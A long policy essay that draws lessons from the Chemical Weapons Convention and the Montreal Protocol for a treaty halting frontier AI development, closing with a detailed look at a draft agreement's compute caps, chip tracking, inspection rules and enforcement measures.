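Eight members declared stockpiles, which together exceeded 70,000 tonnes. The United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023, according to the OPCW (2025). Neither China nor France was among the eight, but both declared former production plants. One of the eight still insists that the OPCW keep its name confidential, so the OPCW refers to it in print as "a State Party". A government can evidently admit to a secret programme and let inspectors watch its destruction without ever acknowledging it in public. Similar confidentiality might also help a government with undeclared AI sites.

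Inspectors then make routine visits to check whether the declarations are true. The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, from nerve agents with hardly any peaceful use to chemicals that factories use in bulk. In 2024 the OPCW carried out 200 inspections of civilian industry, averaging about eleven inspector-days each. Of these, 63 were at sites handling listed chemicals and 137 were at plants that make other organic chemicals and might be able to switch to making weapons.

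Chemical weapons inspectors can't account for every kilogram of chemicals the way nuclear inspectors try to for uranium. Trapp describes their method as closer to risk assessment and statistical spot checks. A visit shows that a factory matches its declaration at the time, but provides little evidence about undeclared factories.

### Challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for challenge inspections of undeclared sites. Any member can demand one at any site in another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members, 31 of the 41, vote against it within twelve hours, which makes it very hard for a suspected state's allies to protect it.

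The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) records no request for a challenge inspection, or for the treaty's formal investigation of alleged chemical weapons use, since the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997. In mid-2025, 51 of the 193 members still had not designated the airports or other points where inspectors would enter.

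A government that requests a challenge inspection may have to reveal its intelligence, and the suspect may demand an inspection in return. The suspect can also delay access to the site for up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country, which gives it time to remove evidence. If the inspectors then find nothing, the suspect looks innocent. The possibility of a challenge inspection didn't deter Syria from cheating, though it may have deterred some other governments.

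Members that wanted an investigation have asked the OPCW for improvised missions in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and Britain. These missions usually depended on the consent of the country concerned. Similarly, an AI treaty might well grant a strong right of inspection but rely on negotiated visits in practice.

### Why China and the chemical companies wanted to join

The Chemical Weapons Convention bars members from selling the most dangerous chemicals to non-members. Since 2000 the ban has also covered the second of its three lists, which includes ingredients of ordinary industrial products. American chemical manufacturers lobbied the Senate to ratify the convention, warning that they could otherwise lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year in exports. China's growing chemical industry had a similar interest, but it is hard to tell how much this influenced the government's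 decision to join.

China also had its own reason to join. The Japanese army left large quantities of chemical weapons in China at the end of the Second World War. The convention requires a state that abandoned chemical weapons on another's territory to pay for destroying them, which gives China a binding claim on Japan and is the closest the treaty comes to a side payment for China. International inspectors monitor the destruction, which was originally due to finish by 2007. The OPCW reports that by the end of 2024 China had declared 153,677 abandoned items and Japan 153,665, and about 77 per cent had been destroyed.

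China's legislature approved ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention in December 1996, but China didn't complete ratification until 25 April 1997, the same day as the United States and four days before the convention entered into force. Both had a practical reason to join by then, because only members could help set up the OPCW and have their citizens hired as inspectors. Still, the timing suggests that China was waiting for the United States, as it seems to be doing with the nuclear test ban. France had already ratified the convention in 1995.

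### Syria joins, and cheats

Syria had not joined the convention when rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus on 21 August 2013. They killed more than 1,400 people, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). The United States and France prepared to bomb Syria in response. Russia, Syria's ally, then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and on 14 September President Bashar al-Assad's government acceded to the convention. By the following summer, ships had carried away the last of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals.

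Few disarmament efforts have moved as quickly as Syria's, which began only after a credible threat of force. But Syria's declaration was false. It listed 26 locations, and the OPCW has reason to believe there were about 100 more, according to the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Government forces soon began dropping chlorine on rebel-held towns, and in 2017 they used sarin again.

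In 2013 the Security Council unanimously threatened measures if Syria failed to comply, but Russia blocked every later attempt to act on the threat.

| Vote | Proposal | Russia | China | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | Require Syria to disarm, and threaten measures if it does not | For | For | For |
| August 2015 | Create a joint UN-OPCW team to identify those responsible for attacks | For | For | For |
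| February 2017 | Impose sanctions over chemical attacks | Veto | Veto | For |
| April 2017 | Condemn a sarin attack and demand cooperation | Veto | Abstained | For |
| October and November 2017 (three votes) | Extend the joint team's mandate | Veto | Abstained | For |
| April 2018 | Create a new investigation | Veto | Abstained | For |

China joined Russia in vetoing several other resolutions on the Syrian war, but on chemical weapons it used its veto only against sanctions. China seems to have objected more to punishing Syria than to investigating it, although its abstentions didn't help the investigators.

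France pushed for both inspection and punishment. In January 2018 it launched a partnership of states that share evidence on chemical attacks and publish the names of people involved. On 14 April that year, a week after an attack on the town of Douma, France joined the United States and Britain in firing missiles at sites linked to Syria's chemical programme. China criticised the strikes as a breach of international law. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have demanded a challenge inspection instead. Doing so would have tested the treaty's strongest tool, but Syria had already misled inspectors for more than four years.

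The OPCW has not attributed any attack after Douma to Assad's forces. The strikes may have deterred him, but he was also winning the war by then and had less need of gas.

### Punishment without the Security Council

No member has a veto in the OPCW. If consensus fails, the Conference can decide by a two-thirds majority of those voting. It did so in June 2018, when it voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation's staff identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks. France supported the change and China opposed it. In April 2020 the investigators reported reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's government had carried out attacks in March 2017. This was the first time OPCW staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The OPCW (2026) lists three further reports against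 the former government, the latest from January 2026.

As Trapp explains, the Executive Council can set a deadline for a member to correct a violation of the convention, and the Conference can then suspend some of that member's rights or recommend joint measures by the members. The Conference can also refer a grave case to the Security Council, which alone can authorise force. In April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with China again opposed. No member had received this penalty before.

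Losing its vote at the OPCW in The Hague mattered little to Assad's government, which was fighting for survival. Syria opened its undeclared sites only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. Inspectors found dozens of hidden bombs and rockets in May 2026, and members restored Syria's vote in July. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that in August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014.

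China or France would be better protected than Syria, which needed Russia's veto in the UN Security Council, because either could itself veto sanctions or force against it. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions or force.

The Skripal case shows how other states can respond when a permanent member of the Security Council is accused of using a chemical weapon. In March 2018 Britain accused Russia of poisoning the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury with a nerve agent, which Russia still denies. Russia could veto any Security Council sanctions, so more than twenty countries, including France, expelled Russian diplomats instead. In 2023 the members of the OPCW did not re-elect Russia to the Executive Council, but it remains a party to the convention.

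The other parties would therefore have to enforce an AI treaty against China or France themselves. They could resume their own development, withhold chips or other goods, or vote to suspend the offender's benefits under the treaty. Because China is only months behind the United States in AI, speed would matter more than it did in Syria, where the first penalty came four years after the March 2017 attacks.

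Beijing may also resist voting rules that could be used against it. China Daily (2025) reported that in November 2025 a Chinese diplomat, Wang Daxue, complained that OPCW members were increasingly calling votes instead of seeking consensus. If penalties under an AI treaty required consensus, China and every other member could veto them.

### What carries over to AI

Chemistry and AI are both dual-use, meaning the same materials and skills serve peaceful and dangerous ends. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and holds types and amounts that fit that use. This rule also covers chemicals not yet invented. A compute cap is easier to apply, because a training run above the limit breaks the rule whatever its purpose. A treaty that banned only dangerous AI would need something like the chemical rule, and inspectors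 would have to judge what a developer meant to do with a general-purpose model.

The chemical industry's support for its treaty will be hard to replicate with frontier AI companies. Chemical companies helped shape the inspection rules and could accept them because the treaty didn't restrict their main business. A freeze would stop frontier AI companies from developing their next product, so they have far more to lose than the drug makers who worried about inspections in the 1990s. Cloud companies and chip buyers that don't develop frontier models might be easier to persuade, especially if staying outside the treaty meant losing access to chips.

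During a challenge inspection, the host may protect commercial secrets by covering sensitive equipment, removing papers and logging off its computers, provided that it makes every reasonable effort to show in other ways that it is complying. In a data centre, inspectors would need to examine the computers themselves. They would need a way to measure how much training had taken place without seeing the model or its data, which is a central problem for any AI inspection scheme.

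Chemical inspectors can also find evidence of sarin long after an attack. It breaks down into recognisable products that can survive in soil and on bomb fragments, and accredited laboratories can identify them. A finished AI training run leaves a model and some records, but its operator can move the model and delete the records, so inspectors would have to rely more on monitoring training while it happens.

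Small covert sites are a problem for any verification system, but how serious a problem depends on what the treaty forbids. Inspectors could verify a compute cap with declarations, chip counts and spot checks, roughly as they do under the chemical weapons treaty, because large training runs need so many chips. A ban on research into better algorithms would be harder to verify, because that research can pass for ordinary computing. The ban on biological weapons faces much the same difficulty, and its largest known violator hid its work among civilian laboratories.

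## How the Montreal Protocol made joining worthwhile

The Chemical Weapons Convention bars members from selling the most dangerous chemicals to countries outside the treaty. The Montreal Protocol, an environmental treaty, had already adopted a broader rule of this kind in 1987, and its negotiators added funding in 1990. China stayed out of the original treaty and joined after the other governments improved the terms.

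The Montreal Protocol limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals, which manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. These gases drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed them to research but, as Finke notes, set no binding limits on emissions. The Protocol followed two years later and entered into force in January 1989. Nearly every country has since joined, and none has withdrawn.

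### Reluctance in Paris and Beijing

France negotiated as part of the European Community (the forerunner of the European Union), whose members were major exporters of CFCs. The United States wanted to phase the chemicals out almost completely, while the Community at first offered only a cap on factory capacity. West Germany and some smaller members wanted deeper cuts, but France, Britain and Italy resisted, partly to protect their producers. The two sides compromised on a freeze at 1986 levels, followed by cuts reaching 50 per cent in 1998. The Community also won the right to meet its consumption limit jointly, so one member could use more if another used less.

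France signed on the first day and ratified in December 1988. It could hardly have stayed out alone, because its neighbours would have had to stop buying CFCs from French factories at a time when they were all building a single market. By March 1989 France wanted much stronger rules. With the Netherlands and Norway, it organised a conference in The Hague at which 24 governments called for a United Nations authority on the atmosphere that could take decisions without unanimity.

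China did not sign the Montreal Protocol in 1987. It used few CFCs per person, but many Chinese families were about to buy their first refrigerator, and refrigerators were cheapest to make with CFCs. Chinese and Indian officials argued that rich countries had caused the damage to the ozone layer and should pay for the substitutes.

The Protocol already let developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year delay each cut by ten years, after which they would face the same limits as everyone else.

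The treaty also barred some trade with countries that did not join. Under the 1987 wording of *Article 4*, which the United Nations Environment Programme reproduces, parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force. They would later stop importing products that contained CFCs and consider banning imports of products made with them. Parties also had to discourage exports of the technology for making and using CFCs. A non-party could escape the import bans if the parties agreed that it was fully complying with the treaty's limits.

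The 1987 trade ban still let countries outside the treaty import CFCs. Only developing-country parties had to stop exporting to non-parties, starting in 1993. Rich countries could keep selling to non-parties such as China, although from 1993 they would have to count those sales as part of their own consumption.

The parties changed the terms in London in June 1990, agreeing to end CFC use in rich countries by 2000 and to bar every party from exporting to non-parties from January 1993. The amended text of UNEP's *Article 4* also treats a state as a non-party for any chemical whose limits it has not accepted, which gave existing members a reason to accept limits on chemicals added later.

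The London Amendment also created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay developing countries' extra costs of switching to substitutes. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, to rise to $240 million if China and India joined. Rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007, according to *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett 2008).

China acceded to the Protocol and its London Amendment on 14 June 1991, a year after the London meeting and 14 months before the amendment entered into force. India followed in June 1992.

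China stayed outside the protocol for 17 months after parties stopped importing CFCs from non-parties, so the original trade ban was probably not enough to make it join. The payments look like a better explanation, but the parties also agreed in London to a tougher ban that would have cut off China's foreign supply of CFCs from 1993. Both came at the same time, so we can't tell from the dates which mattered more.

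### Barrett's model of participation

*International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett 2000) explains why the combination worked. No authority above states can enforce their agreements, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing. Many environmental problems resemble a prisoners' dilemma, in which each state does better by refusing to cooperate, even though all would be better off if all cooperated.

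An example with ten identical states illustrates the problem. Each state that joins the treaty gives up 4 units and brings a benefit of 1 unit to each of the ten, including itself. If all ten join, each receives 10, gives up 4 and ends up 6 ahead. But a state that stays out keeps its 4 units and loses only the 1 that its own joining would have brought it, so each state is 3 units better off staying out, however many others have joined.

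Now suppose that members stop trading with outsiders, and that for every pair of states on opposite sides, each of the two loses 0.5. If *k* of the other nine states have joined, an outsider loses 0.5*k* in trade and a member loses 0.5(9 − *k*). Joining therefore changes a state's payoff by

−3 + 0.5*k* − 0.5(9 − *k*) = *k* − 7.5.

A state now gains by joining once eight others have joined. A side payment of 2 to each state that joins raises its net gain from joining to *k* − 5.5, where *k* is the number of other states that have joined, so six others are enough.

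| Other states inside | Gain from joining, no trade ban | With trade ban | With trade ban and side payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −7.5 | −5.5 |
| 5 | −3 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −3 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| 7 | −3 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| 8 | −3 | +0.5 | +2.5 |
| 9 | −3 | +1.5 | +3.5 |

The ban increases a lone member's loss from 3 to 7.5, because it would also give up trade with the other nine. Everyone staying out is therefore stable, and so is everyone joining. Barrett compares this to a coordination game, in which each player wants to do what the others do.

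Minimum-participation clauses are meant to move states from the first outcome to the second. Suppose the treaty and its trade ban take effect only once nine states have ratified. A state can then ratify early without risk, because it isn't bound until at least eight others are. With the side payment, the clause could require seven ratifications instead of nine.

To take effect, the Montreal Protocol needed eleven ratifications from states and organisations that together accounted for at least two-thirds of CFC consumption in 1986. The consumption requirement mattered more than the number of ratifications, because the treaty could hardly have met it without both the United States and the European Community.

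A minimum-participation clause does not keep states in a treaty once it is in force. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limits greenhouse gases, had such a clause but no trade ban, so it resembles the first column of results in the table. Its clause also gave some states extra bargaining power. Barrett recounts that after the United States refused to ratify, Canada and Japan insisted on easier terms before they would.

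Side payments also have a limit, because the states that pay them must still gain from staying in the treaty. Suppose all ten states in the example have joined, and the six rich ones together pay 2 to each of the four poor ones. Each rich state pays about 1.33, which leaves it only 0.17 better off than if it left. If the poor states demanded 2.5 each, the rich ones would do better to leave. Barrett argues that the hardest problem after 1990 was getting rich countries to pay, rather than getting them to cut their own emissions.

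Members must also be willing to carry out the trade ban, although they lose trade too. Montreal's members had good reason to, because if they had cut production while still trading freely, CFC factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty. Members would then have lost the business without protecting the ozone layer. The threat was credible enough that they never had to use it. Barrett argues in Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009) that the threat also seemed fair, because the fund ensured that poor countries would not be worse off for joining.

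Barrett thinks a treaty that can stop states from staying out can also stop them from cheating, since the worst a cheating member can credibly do is act like a non-member. When Russia threatened to break the CFC limits in the 1990s, the other parties hinted that they would restrict its trade, and he thinks the threat worked. But foreign governments also helped pay to close Russia's CFC factories, so again it's hard to separate the effect of the threat from that of the money.

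Full membership alone doesn't prove that a treaty works, because negotiators can attract every state by asking for very little. Barrett's theory also implies that treaties are harder to enforce when the stakes are high. The more a state gains by not cooperating, the larger the punishment needed to deter it, and the less likely other states are to carry it out.

### Illegal CFC-11

Countries must also detect cheating before they can punish it. In 2018 scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that atmospheric levels of CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam, had been falling more slowly than expected since 2012. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, although the Protocol had required all countries to stop producing CFCs by 2010.

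A year later, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) traced much of the increase to China in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*. They combined frequent air measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan with weather data and computer models to work out where the polluted air had come from. The researchers describe this process in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*.

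Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, plus or minus 3,000 tonnes. This rise accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. Most of it came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces, and new production was the likely source. Rigby and colleagues could not locate the rest of the global increase because few monitoring stations are near other possible sources.

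The New York Times and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already reported that Chinese foam manufacturers were using CFC-11, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*. The Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal factories, and the other parties imposed no trade sanctions. By 2019 eastern China was emitting about 5,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year, less than its 2008–2012 average of 7,200 tonnes, according to measurements published in 2021. Up to 112,000 tonnes of additional CFC-11 may remain in foam and other products and will slowly leak out, but the ozone layer's recovery seems to have avoided a substantial delay.

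Public exposure probably helped reduce CFC-11 production, but some of the decline may have come before Montzka's team published its findings in May 2018. Emissions of two chemicals associated with making CFC-11 fell one to two years before emissions of CFC-11 itself, which suggests that production declined during 2017 and 2018.

Beijing also had little reason to defend the factories. They were breaking Chinese law, and the Multilateral Fund had agreed in 1999 to pay China $150 million to close its CFC production. A government running its own secret AI project would have much more to hide and more to lose by stopping.

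Outsiders detected China's CFC-11 emissions without inspectors or China's permission, but it took them more than five years, even though the gas drifted past foreign instruments. A training run can finish within months and releases nothing that a station in another country could measure. In the CFC-11 case, outsiders published their evidence and left the Chinese government to act. An AI treaty could copy that response only if outsiders had some other kind of evidence to publish.

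### How much would work for AI

Barrett accepts that the starting conditions for protecting the ozone layer were unusually favourable. Ozone loss harmed every country, and substitutes for CFCs cost little compared with the value of preventing deaths from skin cancer. A few companies made most CFCs, and they were also best placed to sell the replacements. CFCs had no military value comparable to that of advanced AI.

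Some countries stood to gain by cutting CFCs on their own, according to *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action*. In the ten-state example, such a country would join without a trade ban because its own benefit would exceed 4. American politics reflected the difference between the Montreal and Kyoto protocols. The Senate approved Montreal unanimously, whereas President George W. Bush cited a 95–0 Senate vote when he rejected Kyoto (Sunstein 2007, *Of Montreal and Kyoto*).

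*The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* (Swanson and Mason, 2002) compared the CFC emissions expected with and without cooperation. It concluded that the Montreal Protocol did more than record what states would have done anyway, although some economists argue that self-enforcing treaties do only that. China's behaviour gives the paper's conclusion some support, since China stayed out in 1987 and joined only after the terms improved.

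Frontier AI also has few producers, but it lacks most of the other advantages. CFC makers could sell a replacement, but AI companies under a freeze would have no substitute for their next model. No leading AI power has offered to stop alone, so an AI treaty would lack the willing first members that Montreal had. It would need a strict minimum-participation clause that either names the United States and China or requires a share of the world's computing power that is unreachable without both.

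A ban on trading chips with outsiders could give them a reason to join, but only while they depend on members for chips. If each state in the example lost 0.2 per pair from the ban instead of 0.5, a state would still lose 1.2 by joining, even with all nine others inside. With a side payment of 2, it would gain by joining once eight others had. A country that learns to make its own chips would therefore need a larger side payment to join.

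The ban would also have to stay narrow. Montreal's parties dropped the idea of banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, because customs officers could not have identified such products. Customs officers would have the same trouble identifying software or medicines developed with a forbidden AI model.

Side payments would be harder to set for frontier AI than they were for CFCs. Engineers could estimate the cost of converting a refrigerator factory, but nobody could estimate as confidently what China would lose by stopping frontier AI, because the loss would include military uses and products that haven't been invented yet.

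Rivalry is the most serious difference. In the example, the basic advantage of staying out is always 3, but a country that continued to develop AI would gain more as more of its competitors stopped. Suppose each additional member adds 0.5 to an outsider's advantage. Joining would then change a state's payoff by 0.5*k* − 7.5, which is still −3 when all nine others have joined. There would be no tipping point, even with a side payment of 2.

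France is unlikely to overtake the leaders even if they stop, so a trade ban and side payments might be enough to make it join. China is close enough to gain a lot from an American pause, so the same incentives would probably fail unless they were much larger than those in the Montreal Protocol.

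## A draft treaty to halt frontier AI development

Trade bans and side payments might bring France into an AI treaty, but China would probably want more, and either country could join and then cheat. The most complete published draft treaty that tries to address these problems comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, California. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles with a commentary on each. Scher and colleagues think superintelligence built with anything like present methods could well cause human extinction, so they want to halt frontier AI development worldwide, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing models.

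They call their numbers best guesses, and they accept that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to sign such a treaty. They wrote the draft to give governments a starting point if that changed.

They estimate that if only the United States and China halted development, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The draft therefore has to cover countries like France, although France would have no part in running the treaty at first.

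### Government by two countries

The treaty's governing body is an Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China. It appoints the head of a Coalition Technical Body, whose staff track chips, review training runs and classify research. The council decides by consensus, and either member can veto anything the technical body does. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change a limit at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both governments approve it.

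Other countries may negotiate for seats, and the council can invite selected ones to its discussions in the meantime. It can also amend the treaty without them. An amendment takes effect as soon as the council's members agree, so France could be bound by a rule it opposed. Scher and colleagues argue that fewer vetoes let the treaty adapt quickly, but they concede that the permanent members of the UN Security Council will join only if the treaty suits their security and economic interests.

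Taiwan needs a special arrangement, because its factories make most of the world's AI chips and Beijing claims it as part of China. The proposed arrangement copies how Taiwan is handled under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty but declares itself bound by its principles, and the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites under an agreement that includes the United States.

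### The limits on training and chips

The draft has a compute cap and, below it, a band in which training needs permission.

| Computation in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No report or approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned, apart from special exceptions |
| Above 10²³ operations, for further training of a model older than the treaty | Banned |

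DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues place near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the cap. The hypothetical 10,000-chip run from the start of the report would have to stop on its third day. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They chose a low cap because they don't know where the danger starts, and to leave a margin for better algorithms, which get more capability from the same computation.

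The draft also regulates chips to keep large runs from going unnoticed. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip from America's Nvidia, would have to keep it in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running efficiently, they need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so smaller clusters are of little use for a banned run.

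Governments would have 120 days after the treaty enters into force to find these clusters, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register of them. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Private owners would keep their chips, but some would have to move small clusters into larger data centres and use them remotely.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with around 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. For the smaller clusters, the treaty would depend heavily on each government searching its own territory while foreign inspectors watch.

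Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Members could normally sell AI chips to one another but not to outsiders. This applies the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members to chips, and the commentary describes it as an incentive to join. Sales of chipmaking machines, even between members, would need the agreement of both Washington and Beijing, because a member could otherwise build a chip industry and then leave the treaty.

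### One training run under the rules

Suppose a French company wants to train a model with 5 × 10²³ operations. It has 1,000 H100s and runs them at 40 per cent of their top speed. Together they perform about 3.4 × 10²² operations a day, so the run will take about 15 days.

The company has already declared its 1,000 chips, since that number is far above the threshold of 16. The planned run exceeds 10²² operations, so France must report it before it starts. France must also let the technical body see all the training code and data and an estimate of the computation. The technical body can refuse the run if it doesn't get enough access. The code may use only techniques on an approved list.

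American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre must then approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse or demand changes. During the 15 days, the technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also test the finished model to check whether the treaty's limits are still low enough. The company keeps the model, and other governments gain no right to use it.

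The treaty would forbid a training run of 2 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take the same chips about two months. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars, unless the United States or China objected. If the company trained one of its older models further, it would reach the limit of 10²³ operations in about three days.

The company would probably mind the inspectors' access more than the wait. The draft entitles the American and Chinese governments to everything the technical body learns, and those countries' companies are the French firm's strongest competitors. It also has safeguards against copying and leaks, but neither the company nor the French government would have much reason to trust them at first.

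### What inspectors could establish

Inspectors would have to confirm that declared chips do only what their owners claim, and that nobody has a large stock of undeclared ones. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to do this, three technical and three that rely on people. The table combines their assessment with Scher and Thiergart's.

| Method | What it could establish | State of development |
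|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips through the supply chain | How many chips exist and who received them | Possible now with enough access; chips that prove their own location need better security |
| Visits to data centres | That declared chips are present and have not left | Ready |
| Devices attached to chips, measuring power use or data traffic | Whether the chips' work matches the owner's declaration | Needs research and testing |
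| Security features inside chips | A detailed record of what the chips did | Needs research, and perhaps new chips |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret sites, banned projects, false declarations | Ready, but success depends on people's loyalty and ability to lie |
| National intelligence | The same, without the suspect's cooperation | Ready, but other countries can't easily check the findings |

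Site visits are the obvious place to start. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes them as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. A visitor can count chips but can't see what they were used for the week before.

One way to fill this gap is to account for the chips' time. The owner logs every job, and inspectors rerun a sample of the jobs on computers that both sides trust. Suppose 1,000 H100s run for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours, at 40 per cent of their top speed. A banned run of 10²⁴ operations would take nearly all of those hours, so inspectors could rule it out by verifying that about 3 per cent of the hours went to other jobs. An unreported run of 10²² operations would take only about 7,000 chip-hours, so they would have to verify 99 per cent to rule it out. This accounting would therefore work much better for the cap than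 for the monitored band below it.

It also needs computers that rivals trust equally, which Scher and Thiergart say would be hard to achieve. They found that most of the methods they reviewed were years from use. They think engineers could design and test one type of secure monitoring device for existing chips in under two years. Scher and colleagues expect it to take two to five years to develop chips that owners can't tamper with, even with help from a capable state. They take that estimate from earlier work by Aarne and others. Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every technical obstacle they identified, but many of those solutions are still only theoretical.

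Until the technology matures, inspectors would need physical access instead. They might have to stay in the larger data centres permanently, and if they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, Article VII would require the owner to switch the chips off. A treaty signed soon could therefore be verifiable but very intrusive. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests gaining experience first by testing methods on exported chips. An exporter could ask a buyer at short notice to return certain chips, or estimate a chip's location from the time it takes to respond to trusted servers.

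The methods that rely on people also create political problems. Under Article X, members must protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum, so China and the United States would each promise to shelter people who had revealed the other's secrets.

### Research that chips do not reveal

Even perfect control of chips would not keep AI at its present level. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. After three years, a training run at the cap of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. Inspectors would then have to watch single chips as closely as they now need to watch clusters of 16.

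Article VIII therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, into ways of training outside monitored sites, and into better AI chips and chipmaking. Work on particular uses of AI, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. The technical body would decide which restricted research could continue under monitoring and which would have to stop. The restriction on chipmaking research would be especially hard for China, which is still building its domestic chip supply chain.

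*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a later paper by the draft's first author, catalogues 28 mechanisms for checking such a ban. Governments could use some of them straight away, including interviewing researchers, rewarding whistleblowers and using their intelligence services. They could also make companies submit statements in which several employees from different departments vouch that no banned research is going on. Such statements are cheap but would not stop a competent adversary.

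For companies that declare themselves, Scher favours automated review, in which an AI system would read their code and report only apparent violations. This would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would need to know that the review happened every time and that nobody had tampered with or fooled it. They could also examine the code for every large training run on monitored chips. If the code contained an unfamiliar method that improved general-purpose AI, somebody would probably have done banned research.

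Scher thinks secret data centres are the hardest part of the problem. He cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett, which found that developers made around half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than 8 H100s provide. Eight H100s is half the size at which the draft requires anyone to declare a cluster. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters.

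Some factors would also make a ban on frontier research easier to enforce. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so researchers who want to push the frontier eventually need more chips, which are easier to notice. Plausibly only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the necessary skills, and most would obey the law. Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. It also seems to apply better to private companies than to a secret state project, whose staff would be protected by their government.

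Delay makes verification harder. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think existing models could do much to advance superintelligence research by themselves. By June 2026, Scher thought AI systems would probably be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty took effect. Inspectors can interview researchers, and disillusioned researchers can defect, but a project in which AI does most of the work has few people who could reveal it. Scher remains uncertain how easily countries could verify a research ban, and warns that governments could use some of the verification tools for political repression.

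### From a complaint to an air strike

The draft sets short deadlines for disputes. A government accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. A dissatisfied accuser can request a challenge inspection, and the accused government must open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision. In the earlier example, inspectors found 10,000 chips missing on day 60. Under these rules, inspectors could enter the site about a week later if the council acted at once, but the chips would have passed the draft's cap almost two months before.

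But the council must approve every challenge inspection by consensus. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its voting rule. Under the convention, three-quarters of the OPCW's council must vote to stop an inspection, while under the draft a single objection is enough. The draft makes no exception for a council member under suspicion, so China and the United States could each block an inspection of itself, and apparently also a formal finding that it had broken the treaty, but France could block neither.

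To address this serious gap, the draft would have the United States and China each run their own verification effort, using their intelligence services and everything the technical body learns. Each could act on its findings without the other's consent.

The milder measures are trade restrictions or sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. If these fail or time is too short, Article XII lets any member with credible evidence take what the draft calls protective actions. That member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. The action must be proportionate and stop once the danger is over, and it may not serve conquest or regime change. The council reviews it only afterwards. Other members promise not to retaliate, so China would agree in advance not to treat a limited American strike on its data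 centres as aggression.

Article XII also applies to countries outside the treaty. They have no duties under it, so the draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and many governments would refuse to interpret that as including a training run.

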